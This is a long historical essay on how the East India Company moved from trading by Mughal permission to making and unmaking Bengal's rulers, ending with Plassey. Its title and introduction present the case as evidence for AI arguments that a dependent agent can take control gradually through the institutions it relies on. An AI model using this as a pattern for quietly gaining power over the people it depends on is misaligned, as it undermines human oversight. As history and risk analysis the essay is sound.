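# How the East India Company went from licensed trader to ruler of Bengal, and what the case shows about dependent agents taking control

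## The Company, the Mughal Empire and how Bengal was governed

The English East India Company was a London trading corporation that received its first charter from Queen Elizabeth I on 31 December 1600. For a century and a half it traded in India with the permission of the Mughal emperors, who then ruled much of the subcontinent, and their provincial governors. Between 1757 and 1772 it gained control of the throne, taxes and army of Bengal, the richest Mughal province. It went on to rule much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858.

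The Company took control of Bengal while it still depended on its host, the society whose permission, labour, credit and taxes it needed. Most of its soldiers were Indian, as were the bankers who lent to it and the officials who collected its revenue. Because of that dependence, the case is cited in arguments about artificial intelligence as evidence that an agent can take control gradually, through existing institutions, while it still needs the people it comes to rule. How far the case supports that claim depends on what the Company was allowed to do and how Bengal was governed before the Company ruled it.

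### A trading company with powers of government

The charter of 1600 gave 216 founding members the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan, an area that includes the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Ilbert's legal history *The Government of India* (1922) compares the Company's first powers to the by-laws of ordinary English towns and trading bodies. The members could make rules for their employees and seamen and enforce them with fines and prison, as long as the rules did not contradict English law. They had no express power to wage war or conduct diplomacy. The commentary in *Charter of the East India Company* notes that this put them at a disadvantage against their Dutch rival, which had both powers.

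At first, members invested in individual voyages and took a share of what those voyages earned. From 1612 they pooled their money in a joint stock, a common fund in which investors hold shares, and in 1657 a charter from Oliver Cromwell merged several such funds into one. The next charter, in 1661, gave each member one vote for every £500 of stock. The members elected a governor and 24 managers every year. The managers were later called directors, and their board, the Court of Directors, ran the Company from London.

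The Company was hard to run from London. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), a study of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, reports that the directors met three times a week. But a ship took about five months to reach Asia, so a question and its answer took about ten, during which a war could begin and end. Company servants made the day-to-day decisions. They were salaried British employees who ran the Company's trading posts in India and also traded for themselves. Contemporaries called the posts factories, though they were warehouses and offices. The Company fortified the larger ones.

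Successive kings enlarged the Company's powers. The charter of 1661 let it govern its forts, send warships, men and ammunition to defend its trading posts, and appoint the commanders. It could also make peace or war with any people "that are not Christians" in the places where it traded. In 1669 Charles II granted it the island of Bombay, which he had acquired when he married a Portuguese princess, for a rent of £10 a year. A charter of 1677 let it mint coins there for use in the East but not in England. Another in 1683 added the express power to raise, arm and train troops and to impose martial law. In that charter the king kept sovereignty over the forts and the right to intervene in questions of peace and war.

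The Company's judicial powers were broader than a trading firm would seem to need. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* points to a phrase in the 1661 charter that let each governor and council judge both the Company's own people and anyone who "shall live under them", which included Indian residents of the settlements. In 1678 the council at Madras, on the south-east coast, decided that the phrase entitled it to try all civil and criminal cases, and began to sit as a court twice a week. A new charter finally excluded lawsuits between Indians from the English municipal courts in 1753, unless both parties agreed to go there.

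The English crown had given the Company the right to raise soldiers, hold courts and mint coins some eighty years before it ruled a province. An English king could authorise the Company to fight an Indian ruler, but not to buy cloth in that ruler's towns, which required permission from the Mughals.

### The offices of a Mughal province

In theory, a Mughal province belonged to a single imperial system. As Marshall (1988) describes this design in *Late Mughal Bengal*, the emperor appointed the senior officials, moved them between provinces and dismissed them when he pleased. Much of the revenue went to the imperial treasury or was granted, as the taxes from particular lands, to pay for troops and officers in the emperor's service.

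The emperor divided each province's government in two to stop any one official from taking control of it. The governor, whom Europeans called the nawab, held the nizamat, the office responsible for the army, policing and criminal justice. A provincial treasurer, the diwan, held the diwani, the office with the right to collect revenue and judge civil cases. Banglapedia's *Diwani*, an article in the national encyclopaedia of Bangladesh, stresses that the emperor appointed both men directly. The diwan had no army, but he could send the province's revenue to the capital without asking the governor, who therefore had no treasury of his own from which to pay his troops.

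The arrangement restrained a member of the imperial family at least once. Around the start of the eighteenth century, Prince Azim-us-Shan, the emperor's grandson and governor of Bengal, pressed his diwan, or treasurer, Murshid Quli Khan, to release money irregularly. The diwan complained to the emperor. According to Banglapedia, the emperor reprimanded the prince and backed the diwan.

The zamindars ranked below these two offices. They held rights over land, collected revenue from cultivators and passed a share to the state. Banglapedia applies the term both to semi-independent chiefs, who paid tribute and otherwise ran their own affairs, and to peasant proprietors. The Mughals collected land revenue directly from peasants in parts of northern India, but *The Role of the Zamindars in Bengal (1707-1772)* (Akhtar, 1973) finds that they could not do so in Bengal, which lay far from the capital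 among half-subdued neighbours. They left the work to zamindars, who also kept order, judged disputes, supplied armed men and maintained roads and embankments, so removing them would have meant replacing most of rural government.

The Company was itself one of Bengal's minor tax collectors long before it taxed the whole province. It had bought the revenue rights over three small towns that made up early Calcutta, and Moreland records in *The Agrarian System of Moslem India* that it gave the council member in charge of them the title of Zamindar.

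Bankers lent zamindars the money to meet their revenue payments and also served the provincial government. The greatest banking house was that of the Jagat Seths, a family whose title means "bankers of the world". The Week's *Bankrolling a battle* (2020) reports that the family had a monopoly on minting, collected revenue for the nawab, and lent to him, to merchants and to the European companies. A ruler of Bengal who quarrelled with them therefore put his coinage and credit at risk.

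The whole administration also needed clerks who could read and write Persian. Akhtar's sources include Mughal manuals of procedure, grants of office and written orders, all in Persian. Anyone who wanted the revenue, including a conqueror, had to find people who understood the records. Persian remained an official language of the Company's own government until 1837.

### How the nawabs made Bengal their own

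Emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707 after more than twenty years of war in southern India. The war had exhausted his treasury, and Banglapedia's *Murshid Quli Khan* reports that official salaries had fallen three years behind. The court depended on money from Bengal. From 1702 Murshid Quli Khan, the diwan who had resisted the prince, sent one crore rupees (ten million, or a hundred lakh) a year. This dependence made it difficult for the emperor to discipline him.

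Murshid Quli Khan used the opening. He lost his Bengal post after Aurangzeb's death, returned in 1710, and became deputy governor in 1713 and governor in 1717. By the end he was simultaneously governor of Bengal and Orissa, diwan of the neighbouring province of Bihar, and military magistrate of several districts. He turned tax grants held by imperial officers in Bengal into land that paid the treasury directly, and compensated the officers with land in Orissa, much of which the Mughals did not yet control. He also hired contractors to collect the land revenue and took security bonds from them. Within two or three generations people called these contractors' families zamindars too, and many carried the title of raja. Smaller landholders who could not meet the higher revenue demand lost their estates, and fewer, larger landholders replaced them.

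The official who had shown that the diwani and nizamat could work as separate offices later did more than anyone to end that separation. Under the nawabs who followed him, the diwan, or treasurer, was the nawab's employee, and no emperor was strong enough to send his own.

By 1740 little of the old design remained. That year Alivardi Khan took the governorship by force and obtained the emperor's approval afterwards. He filled offices as he liked, and the tribute to Delhi became irregular. Marshall calls the result a virtually autonomous state. It depended on a loose coalition of soldiers, large landholders and bankers, which held together well enough while each group gained from it. In one explanation of the empire's decline, the bankers helped cause it. Between 1650 and 1750 the large firms moved their credit from the emperor's government to regional rulers and joined them in collecting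 revenue.

But even Alivardi Khan wanted the emperor's endorsement. The emperor could no longer choose who governed Bengal, but his approval still made a governor's rule lawful. That authority became very useful to the Company in 1765, when a nearly powerless emperor granted it the diwani, the once separate office that the nawabs had absorbed.

For a foreign trader, the same gap was at first mostly a nuisance. The Company needed a farman, a written order in the emperor's name, but one emperor's farman might mean nothing to the next (Bhattacharya, 1969, *The East India Company and The Economy of Bengal From 1704-1740*). Provincial rulers did not always respect farmans either. Murshid Quli Khan refused to let the Company buy more villages around Calcutta even after it had a farman.

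### Why Bengal mattered to the Company

The Company put up with this because it wanted Bengal's cloth. Bengal's weavers made fine muslins and silks that Europeans could not match, and its rivers made it cheap to bring goods from scattered workshops to the ports. Prakash, in *Textile Manufacturing and Trade Without and With Coercion*, calculates that textiles and raw silk made up 81 per cent of the English Company's exports from Asia in 1698–1700. Bengal alone supplied 42 per cent of the total in those years and 54 per cent by 1777–79. Srivastava gives 70 per cent for the late 1720s. Prakash and Srivastava may be measuring different things, but on either's figures the Company had no substitute for Bengal of similar size.

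Bengal's rulers also gained from the trade. Europe made little that Indian buyers wanted, so the companies paid mostly in precious metals, which India needed steadily for its coinage and mined almost none of. The trade also brought in customs duties. Prakash thinks these gains explain why Mughal officials so routinely allowed Europeans to settle and trade.

The bargain also rested on a balance of force. European ships could beat Asian ones, but for a long time European traders on land were almost helpless. Each side could hurt the other but would suffer losses itself, so both usually preferred to settle.

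The Company was small beside the state that licensed it. At the exchange rate Prakash uses, the Company's exports from all of Asia came to roughly £370,000 a year in 1698–1700. The revenue that Murshid Quli Khan began sending to the emperor soon afterwards was worth about £1.25 million a year, more than three times as much, and that was only the part of Bengal's taxes that left the province. The Company could have grown for decades as a trader without approaching the income available to whoever controlled the diwani.

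### Agent of the Crown and guest of the Mughals

The Company thus answered to two authorities. In English law it was an agent of the Crown, with powers that a king had delegated and could limit. In India it was a licensed guest, one of several groups of foreign merchants who stayed as long as the emperor and the nawab found them useful. People at the time mostly left alone what a modern reader would see as a contradiction, because they were used to what historians call layered sovereignty, in which several bodies hold overlapping powers of government and none has final authority. The French jurist Jean Bodin had argued in 1576 that sovereignty could not be shared, but Srivastava reads him as prescribing a cure for the disorder he saw, not describing how states worked.

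The directors learned to use Mughal and English authority against each other. They told their servants to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name, not the English nation's, so that no one else in London could claim the rights. In the 1680s they took an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, to court and won, but the judges held that the Company's monopoly came from the king. Within two years the directors were claiming that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed. When the Company set up a town government at Madras in 1687, its governor in London wanted the charter to carry the Company's seal instead of the king's. He feared that officers with royal commissions would get "the wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" and stop taking orders.

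The Company wanted to rule in India some seventy years before it had the means, but this ambition did not amount to a plan for taking Bengal. In 1689 the directors wrote that revenue deserved as much care as trade, since "'tis that must make us a nation in India". Ilbert reads this as an open announcement of the policy that led to the annexations of the next century, and the letter is hard to reconcile with the old view that the merchants became rulers by accident. But the letter went to Bombay, and the directors' model was the Dutch company, which paid for its forts and soldiers out of local taxes. At that date the Company still needed Mughal permission everywhere in the empire.

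Srivastava argues that the conquest of Bengal changed the basis on which the Company claimed to govern. The directors had treated their powers of government as a privilege from the Crown, but after the conquest they increasingly described them as the Company's own right. When they petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", while by the early 1770s they spoke only of rights. This change of wording is weak evidence by itself, and the letter of 1689 shows that the directors had thought of themselves as more than traders long before the conquest. The Company's power had certainly changed, though, because by the 1770s it had an army and Bengal's taxes to back its claims.

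The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Elizabeth I charters the Company |
| 1661 | Charles II allows it to make peace or war with non-Christians |
| 1677 | It gains the right to mint coins at Bombay |
| 1690 | It settles at Calcutta, in Bengal |
| 1707 | Emperor Aurangzeb dies |
| 1709 | The Company completes its merger with an English rival |
| 1717 | Emperor Farrukhsiyar grants it a farman; Murshid Quli Khan becomes governor of Bengal |
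| 1740 | Alivardi Khan seizes the governorship |
| 1757 | The Company defeats the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey and helps to replace him |
| 1764 | It wins the battle of Buxar |
| 1765 | Emperor Shah Alam II grants it the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| 1769–70 | Famine strikes Bengal |
| 1772 | The Company takes direct charge of revenue collection |
| 1773 and 1784 | Parliament passes its first major laws on the government of British India |
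| 1813 | Parliament ends the Company's monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | Parliament ends its trading functions altogether |
| 1857 | Indian soldiers of the Bengal army rebel |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India |

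## Trading by permission in Mughal India, 1600 to 1756

In 1615 the Company had permission to live in an Indian port and pay customs there. By 1756 it had a fortified town at Calcutta, where it collected rents, judged disputes and sheltered people whom the nawab wanted to arrest. Mughal emperors and princes had given the Company written grants of most of the powers that made this change possible, and the Company's men had used those powers more widely than the rulers intended.

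### The first permits

Sir Thomas Roe, the ambassador of James I, obtained the permit of 1615 from Emperor Jahangir. It allowed the English to live at Surat, the main port of western India, and to travel inland and trade, with a duty of 3½ per cent on imported goods and 2 per cent on silver (Bhattacharya, 1954, *The East India Company and the Economy of Bengal from 1704 to 1740*). It gave them no land and no authority over Indians. The Company made Surat its headquarters in western India, and Roe advised it to seek nothing more. He wrote that profit lay "at sea and in quiet trading" and that garrisons and land wars were a mistake.

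The Company got permission to build its first important fort in India from a ruler outside the Mughal Empire. In 1639 a local lord on the south-east coast, a subject of the declining kingdom of Vijayanagara, let it build one at Madras. He also exempted its goods from duty, allowed it to coin money and gave it half of the port's customs revenue. The Company built Fort St George there and asked each new overlord for more. The National Archives catalogue lists a further grant from the Vijayanagara king to the Company's agent, Ivie, a later one from the king of Golconda, and then grants of villages and coining rights from the Mughal commander Zulfikar Khan. In 1741 two Maratha generals promised in writing to leave the English settlements alone.

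The Company's great advantage in Bengal was a fixed fee. Emperor Shah Jahan let the Company's ships into the province in 1634. In 1651 his son Prince Shuja, the governor, exempted the Company from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. A few years later the head of one of its trading posts lost the document granting the exemption on a journey to Madras, but the Company went on claiming it.

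The fee stayed the same while the trade grew. By 1680 the Company was buying £150,000 of goods a year in Bengal. A duty of 3½ per cent on that sum would have come to £5,250, while the fee of 3,000 rupees was worth about £375. Shuja left Bengal in 1657 to fight for the throne, and his successors did not think his permit bound them. A later governor renewed it twice. In 1680 Emperor Aurangzeb issued a farman, but its wording was so ambiguous that the English thought it cancelled the 3½ per cent duty and local officials thought it imposed the duty.

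### The war of 1686 to 1690

By then the directors wanted revenue and fortified towns as well as trade. Gerald Aungier, the governor of Bombay, had told them in 1677 to manage their commerce "with your sword in your hands", and the quarrel over duties in Bengal gave them a reason to use force. They wanted a stronghold near the mouth of the Ganges, and wrote that it would grow into a city like Madras if their men could hold it for four or five years. They even suggested a surprise attack on Dacca, the seat of the Mughal governor.

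Fighting began in 1686, and the English soon had to abandon Hugli, their main trading post on the Hugli River. Job Charnock, the Company's agent, retreated downstream, stopped at the village of Sutanati, and moved on to Hijli, near the sea. The Company then replaced him with Captain Heath, who tried and failed to seize the port of Chittagong, then withdrew to Madras. The English were also losing in western India, where Mughal forces besieged Bombay.

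In 1690 the Company's council at Bombay made peace. Aurangzeb told the governor of Bengal that the English had repented and petitioned for pardon, and that they could trade as before. Charnock returned to Sutanati that August and founded the settlement that became Calcutta. In February 1691 the emperor restored the old terms, including the annual fee of 3,000 rupees.

The Company lost the war but kept its privileges. Bhattacharya argues that Aurangzeb allowed this because he wanted the income from its trade and feared its ships, which could disrupt commerce across the Arabian Sea and stop pilgrims from reaching Mecca.

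But on land, the Company still needed the emperor's permission to trade. The empire was united enough for one ruler to punish the English in both Bombay and Bengal, so they could not escape him by moving to another province. Their inland posts, where they bought silk, cloth and saltpetre (an ingredient of gunpowder), were within easy reach of Mughal troops. The English saved their lives by retreating to Madras, but they lost Bengal's trade.

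### Three villages at Calcutta

A rebellion gave the Company the fortified base it had failed to win by force. In 1696 Sobha Singh, a zamindar in western Bengal, rose against the Mughals, and the authorities let the English, French and Dutch fortify their settlements for defence. The English built Fort William at Calcutta. In 1698 Prince Azim-us-Shan, then governor, allowed them to buy the zamindari rights over three villages: Sutanati, Calcutta and Govindpur. The Company paid the prince 16,000 rupees for his permission and the previous holders 1,300. It also owed the Mughal treasury about 1,195 rupees a year in revenue.

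The purchase gave the Company a place in Mughal government and a zamindar's usual powers over the inhabitants. Unlike most zamindars, the Company also had a European fort, a fleet, and a royal charter that already let it judge anyone living under its rule. Wealthy Indian families moved to the town for its safety and trade.

The Company's council at Calcutta then began to keep residents out of the nawab's reach. In 1733 Shuja Khan, who had succeeded Murshid Quli Khan as nawab, demanded an Armenian merchant named Khwaja Nazar, who faced proceedings at his court. The council had stopped Nazar from sailing to Europe, but it would not let the nawab's men take him because it feared that the court would next demand "every man of substance out of the place". It offered 20,000 rupees to settle the matter, and the nawab asked for 50,000.

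A more serious quarrel began that spring when Goorbux, a visitor from Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, seized Omichand, a merchant under English protection. The council sent soldiers to free Omichand. They killed six of Goorbux's men, and the council imprisoned Goorbux. Shuja Khan objected that both merchants were the emperor's subjects and should come before him as governor. The English held Goorbux until he escaped in 1736. A zamindar could settle disputes among villagers, but that right hardly extended to holding a man from the capital for three years against the nawab's wishes.

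### The farman of 1717

The Company also wanted one imperial grant that every provincial official would have to respect. In 1715 John Surman led an embassy to Delhi with presents worth about £30,000. The embassy's surgeon, William Hamilton, helped the Company's case by curing Emperor Farrukhsiyar of a dangerous illness. The emperor approved the embassy's petitions at the end of 1716, and the Company received separate farmans for Bengal, Hyderabad and Ahmedabad.

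The Bengal farman confirmed duty-free trade for the same 3,000 rupees a year. It also confirmed the Company's hold on the three villages and let it acquire 38 more nearby for a further 8,121 rupees a year. It required officials to hand over anyone, Indian or European, who owed the Company money. Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman* summarises further orders from the emperor's chief minister. These allowed the chief of an English trading post to issue a dastak, a pass that let goods through the customs posts without inspection. They also allowed the Company to use the mint at Murshidabad three days a week, provided this did not harm the nawab's interests.

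That condition let Murshid Quli Khan refuse the Company use of the mint. He could also block its purchase of the villages, which required the diwan's consent. He persuaded the zamindars not to sell to the Company. Its brokers and other dependants then bought most of the villages, and the ownership and revenue of the land became thoroughly confused. When the English sent twenty chests of silver to be coined, the nawab's officials told them that the head of the mint was dangerously ill and that the silver could not be coined until he recovered or died.

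Bhattacharya traces the refusal mainly to the banker Fatehchand, who held the title Jagat Seth. Fatehchand bought the silver the English imported and influenced its price. He also set the discounts on different kinds of rupee, which by one English estimate earned him seven or eight lakh rupees a year. If the Company coined its own silver, he stood to lose on both.

The nawab let the duty-free trade continue and issued orders supporting the passes. The Company's annual purchases in Bengal rose from £278,593 in 1717 to £363,979 in 1729. At 3½ per cent, the duty on the 1729 purchases would have been about £12,700, while the fee was still worth only about £375.

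### How private traders used the Company's pass

The men who issued the passes were Company servants with their own businesses. A simplified example with invented figures shows what a pass was worth.

An Indian merchant and a Company servant each buy 10,000 rupees' worth of salt and spend 1,000 rupees on boats to take it up the Ganges to Patna. The merchant pays 5 per cent customs on the salt, or 500 rupees, so his cargo costs him 11,500. The servant shows a dastak and pays no customs, so his cargo costs him 11,000. He sells it for 11,300 and makes 300 rupees. If the merchant matches that price, he loses 200. Once the merchant gives up the route and the servant takes over his business, the nawab loses 500 rupees in customs on every such cargo.

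The servant could also lend his pass to the merchant for a fee. If he charged 250 rupees, the two men would each gain 250 and the nawab would again lose 500. In 1729 Shuja Khan's government accused the English of something close to this, saying they issued passes for goods already sold to merchants outside Calcutta.

The Company and the nawab's government disagreed about what the farman covered. In 1727 the nawab's officers seized a large quantity of salt from English boats bound for Patna. His government said that the exemption applied to goods entering or leaving the country, not to local produce that the English carried between Indian markets. It argued that if the English continued, they would undersell everyone else, take over all the province's trade and leave many people without a living. The Calcutta council replied that it had not violated the farman. English use of the exemption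 for local trade later helped to cause a war with another nawab, Mir Qasim.

The council's conduct suggests that it knew its position was weak. It banned everyone from sending Bengal salt with the Patna fleet, but the fleet's soldiers ignored the ban. In 1732 they carried so much salt that the council feared a mutiny if it unloaded the boats. The Company bought the cargo from them and approved a payment of 15,000 rupees to settle with the nawab. Earlier that year, the local governor at Patna had complained that the English were passing off private trade as the Company's. Hugh Barker, the head of the post there, had the Company's representative say that all the trade belonged to the Company, and promised Calcutta that he would try to hide the rest.

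### How the nawabs made the Company pay

A nawab could punish the Company without attacking Calcutta, because a large share of its silver, goods and agents was scattered among inland posts, boats and cloth markets. He could stop the boats, forbid merchants to deal with the English, surround a trading post with soldiers or arrest the Company's Indian staff.

In 1726 Murshid Quli Khan's officials demanded 44,000 rupees in extra revenue from the Calcutta villages. They imprisoned the Company's representative at court, and the nawab's steward had him whipped. The English answered by stopping Indian shipping on the river below Fort William. Ship captains and merchants complained to the nawab that this would ruin them. Fatehchand mediated, and in 1727 the Company paid 20,000 rupees for the prisoners' release and an order forbidding similar demands.

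The protests show how much Bengal's merchants had come to depend on trade that the English could interrupt. Bhattacharya thinks this dependence explains why leading merchants eventually sided with the Company against their own ruler. He also notes that the trade was still small compared with Bengal's whole economy. But the people most exposed to it had money and access to the nawab.

The English did worse in 1731. After men died in a clash at a customs post, Shuja Khan stopped English business across the province. He made the zamindars sign a promise to ignore English passes, and sent officers to measure five years of trade so that he could claim customs on it. The trading post at Kasimbazar, beside the capital, had about forty men, and its council told Calcutta that resistance would be madness. The council gave the nawab a written undertaking that, in Calcutta's view, annulled the farman.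 It defended this as a way of saving the year's trade, and suggested the Company could repudiate the promise at a better time.

Shuja Khan could also encourage the Company's competitors. During a dispute with the English in 1736, he let the flag of the Habsburg emperor fly over the closed trading post of the Ostend merchants, whom the English and Dutch had paid him to drive out. The English raised their offer and settled the dispute for 55,000 rupees.

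Alivardi Khan, who ruled from 1740 to 1756, used the same methods. Richard Becher, a former head of the English post at Dacca, gave two examples in evidence printed in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* of 1773. In about 1745 Alivardi took 3.5 lakh rupees from the Company towards the cost of fighting the Marathas, who raided Bengal almost every year. A few years later, after a British naval squadron seized a cargo that belonged to an Armenian merchant in Bengal, Alivardi stopped the Company's trade and surrounded its posts for months. The Company eventually paid compensation, although its orders from London were not to pay.

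Becher believed that Alivardi never went further because he understood what the trade was worth to his country. Hill (1903), in *Three Frenchmen in Bengal*, repeats a story that Alivardi compared Europeans to bees, which make honey when left in peace and attack when disturbed. Some of his advisers wanted to reduce the Europeans to ordinary merchants at the mercy of local officials. Hill allows that Alivardi may have been too old to fight them. Expelling the English would also have cost him their silver and the payments that ended each quarrel.

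### Siraj ud-Daulah takes Calcutta

Alivardi died in April 1756. His grandson and successor, Siraj ud-Daulah, was about twenty. He soon complained that the English were building new fortifications at Calcutta, had cheated him of duties by giving passes to people with no right to them, and were sheltering his subjects.

All three complaints had some basis. Alivardi had allowed Europeans to fortify only against Maratha raids, and by 1756 that danger had nearly passed. The passes had caused trouble for thirty years. The best-known fugitive was Krishnadas, the son of an important official at Dacca, who had come to Calcutta with his family's wealth. Charles Manningham, a member of the Calcutta council, told the Commons committee that Krishnadas had only stopped there on a journey. But Becher had heard that Krishnadas arrived in March and stayed until the town fell, and thought the Company, as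 merchants living under the nawab's protection, should never have taken him in.

Siraj ud-Daulah sent the brother of his chief of spies to Calcutta as a messenger. He arrived in disguise, and the governor, Roger Drake, threw him out. In early June the nawab surrounded Kasimbazar with about 30,000 men. William Watts, the head of the post, had about fifty soldiers and mostly useless guns. He and his colleague Collet described what followed in letters printed in *Bengal in 1756-57*, a collection of records. Watts went out to negotiate, as English chiefs usually did. The nawab arrested him and made him promise that within fifteen days the English at Calcutta would demolish their new fortifications and hand over the fugitives. They would also have to repay any duties lost through false passes.

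The army then marched on Calcutta. Drake fled to the ships on 19 June with the military commander and several councillors, and many of the remaining soldiers got drunk. The nawab's men took Fort William the next day. They shut their European prisoners overnight in a small punishment cell, later known as the Black Hole, where most of them suffocated. One English account gives 123 dead out of 146, and a French letter in *Bengal in 1756-57* gives 132 out of about 160. Many later historians think both figures are too high.

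Watts and Collet were sure money would have prevented the attack. The nawab's treasurer had asked them for a crore of rupees and then twenty lakh, and Coja Wajid, a merchant close to the nawab, told them he had gone to Calcutta four times to urge a payment. But they had surrendered Kasimbazar without a fight, which gave them a reason to blame Calcutta. Manningham, who had fled with Drake, remembered Coja Wajid telling the English that money was not the object. Becher at first thought a payment and the return of Krishnadas would have been enough to prevent the attack. After talking to the nawab's former officials, he concluded that Siraj ud-Daulah would have attacked anyway, for wealth and glory.

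The nawab's treatment of the other Europeans gives Watts and Collet some support. He demanded twenty lakh rupees each from the French and the Dutch, threatened them with his army, and settled for about three lakh from the French and four and a half from the Dutch. Both kept their settlements, though neither was sheltering Krishnadas.

Siraj ud-Daulah renamed Calcutta Alinagar and put his own governor in charge. The English survivors gathered on ships at Fulta, thirty miles downriver, and he left them there. Earlier nawabs had dealt with a Company that had few soldiers in Bengal and little hope of getting more. By 1756 it had an army at Madras, where it had been fighting the French, and Drake's council wrote there for help.

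## Making and replacing the rulers of Bengal, 1757 to 1765

In the eight years after 1757, the Company's men in Bengal removed three nawabs and dictated terms to a fourth. They backed Indian candidates for the throne instead of claiming it themselves. They lent these candidates soldiers and took payment in money, land and privileges. Both the English and the French had already used this method in southern India.

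### The Carnatic wars

The Nizam of Hyderabad, the most powerful ruler in the south, died in 1748, and his relatives fought to succeed him. A second contest broke out over the Carnatic, the coastal country around Madras. Joseph François Dupleix, the governor of the French settlement at Pondicherry, lent troops to a claimant in each. In 1749 his allies killed the nawab of the Carnatic in battle, and the English Company backed the dead man's son, Muhammad Ali.

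Robert Clive, a Company clerk turned soldier, made his name in this war. In 1751 he seized Arcot, the Carnatic capital, with about 200 Europeans and 300 sepoys, Indian infantrymen trained and armed in the European manner, and then held it through a fifty-day siege. By 1753 Muhammad Ali was nawab, and *The Making of British India* (Muir, 1915) says he knew he was at the Company's mercy. The French were equally successful at Hyderabad, where the Marquis de Bussy's troops kept a new Nizam in power. In return, the Nizam gave the French the revenue of several coastal districts to pay for the troops.

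A claimant in these wars usually had followers and a plausible title but not enough reliable infantry. A European company could lend him troops, and he promised to pay for them out of the taxes he hoped to control. If he won, he still had rivals, so he could not safely send the troops away. He kept paying for them, and the company could threaten to withdraw them or lend them to someone else.

People in Bengal knew about the southern wars. John Zephaniah Holwell, who took command at Calcutta after Governor Drake fled in 1756, told the directors that the old nawab, Alivardi Khan, had warned his grandson Siraj ud-Daulah about them before he died. According to Holwell, Alivardi said that the Europeans had used their kings' quarrels as a pretext to seize and divide the emperor's lands in the south, and that Siraj must not let the English have "fortifications or soldiers". Holwell heard about the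 speech second-hand, and it suited him to show that Siraj had always meant to attack. But the danger was real, since European troops were by then keeping rulers in power at Hyderabad and in the Carnatic.

### The recovery of Calcutta

Madras answered the Calcutta council's appeal by sending a squadron under Admiral Charles Watson and an army under Clive. They retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757. Siraj ud-Daulah marched back towards the town, and in early February Clive led his men straight through the nawab's camp. The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, admitted that the attack had not gone as well as hoped, but said it seemed to have made the nawab eager for peace.

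The two sides signed the Treaty of Alinagar on 9 February. The nawab confirmed the privileges in the farman of 1717, including the villages that earlier nawabs had kept from the Company. He also let the Company fortify Calcutta as it liked and coin money there. He promised to return only the property that his men had taken on his orders and accounted for. The council promised in return not to shelter anyone who had accounts to settle with his government. Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* prints the text with the names of the officials who endorsed it for the nawab, including Mir Jafar and Rai Durlabh, who were plotting against him within three months.

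On 12 February Clive also promised that the English would treat the nawab's enemies as their own. But Britain and France were now at war, and in March Clive and Watson attacked Chandernagore, the main French settlement in Bengal. EBSCO's *Battle of Plassey* describes the attack as a violation of the nawab's authority. Clive had 700 Europeans and about 1,600 Indian troops, and Watson's warships got past the vessels the French had sunk in the channel. Earlier nawabs had been able to play one European company off against another, but after Chandernagore fell, Siraj ud-Daulah had no strong European rival to the English left in his province. He gave protection and pay to Jean Law, the head of the French post at Kasimbazar, and the English believed he was writing to Bussy for help.

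### The plot

In late April William Watts, the Company's agent near the nawab's capital, sent Clive an offer from Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the nawab's army and a brother-in-law of Alivardi Khan. Mir Jafar had sent for an Armenian merchant, Khwaja Petrus, and told him that most of the senior officers were ready to desert if the English would help them set up another ruler. He also asked what money and land the Company wanted.

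The council's Select Committee, the small group that handled war and diplomacy, discussed the offer on 1 May and accepted it. Roger Drake and Richard Becher explained why in a letter to London that July. They said the nawab was slow to carry out the treaty, would break it once he felt strong enough, and was inviting the French back. They also thought someone would probably overthrow him anyway, and that the Company would gain little by staying out, whereas if it joined, "we might make our own terms".

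The conspirators had different reasons for wanting a new nawab. Mir Jafar wanted the throne. The National Army Museum reports that Mahtab Rai, head of the Jagat Seths, Bengal's greatest banking family, feared that Siraj ud-Daulah would seize the family's money. The Company wanted compensation for the loss of Calcutta, the permanent exclusion of the French, and land revenue to support a garrison. Its servants also stood to receive presents, which Drake and Becher did not mention among their motives.

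They also left out Omichand, the merchant whom English soldiers had freed from a visitor's custody in 1733. He was a go-between in the plot and demanded a large payment to keep quiet. Clive had two versions of the treaty drawn up and showed Omichand the one that promised him the money. Mir Jafar swore to the other version, which left out the payment.

Watts's draft treaty reached Calcutta on 17 May. The committee found the terms much better for the Company than those it had asked for. Mir Jafar was promising money from a treasury he did not yet control, and neither he nor the English seem to have known how much was in it. He swore to the treaty on 5 June.

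Meanwhile the English tried to look harmless. They put their troops into quarters and, on Mir Jafar's advice, asked the nawab to withdraw the army he had camped at Plassey, between Calcutta and his capital at Murshidabad. On 13 June, as Clive's troops set out, Clive sent the nawab what amounted to a declaration of war. According to the History Weblog (2016), he proposed that Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and Jagat Seth judge their dispute.

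### Why most of the nawab's army did not fight

Clive reached Plassey in the early hours of 23 June. He had about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys and eight guns, and he estimated the nawab's army at 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, with more than forty guns. He could not be sure of his ally Mir Jafar, who had patched up his quarrel with the nawab shortly before. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, quotes Watts as saying that this raised doubts about whether Mir Jafar would act.

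The English took cover in a mango grove behind mud banks while the nawab's guns fired at them for several hours. Clive planned to hold out until dark and then attack the camp. About noon the nawab's men pulled their guns back to camp, and the English occupied a pond with high banks from which some French gunners had been firing. The nawab's troops came out again and tried to bring up their cannon, but English fire drove them back and killed four or five of their most senior officers. Clive saw that the army was wavering and stormed the edge of the camp, and the rest of the nawab's men fled. Clive had 22 men killed and 50 wounded, and thought about 500 of the enemy had died.

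All this time a large body of troops had stood off to the English right. They gave no signal, so the English fired on them several times to keep them away. That evening they sent Clive their congratulations, and Mir Jafar visited him the next morning. Rai Durlabh also commanded troops for the nawab that day. Clive did not say how many of the nawab's 50,000 men fought, but conspirators held important commands, and the troops who did fight lost several of their leaders in the afternoon. Mir Jafar kept his bargain only by not attacking. If the English had lost, he could have told the nawab that he had stayed loyal.

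Siraj ud-Daulah fled to Murshidabad and then up the river. Mir Jafar's men caught him, and Mir Jafar's son Miran had him killed.

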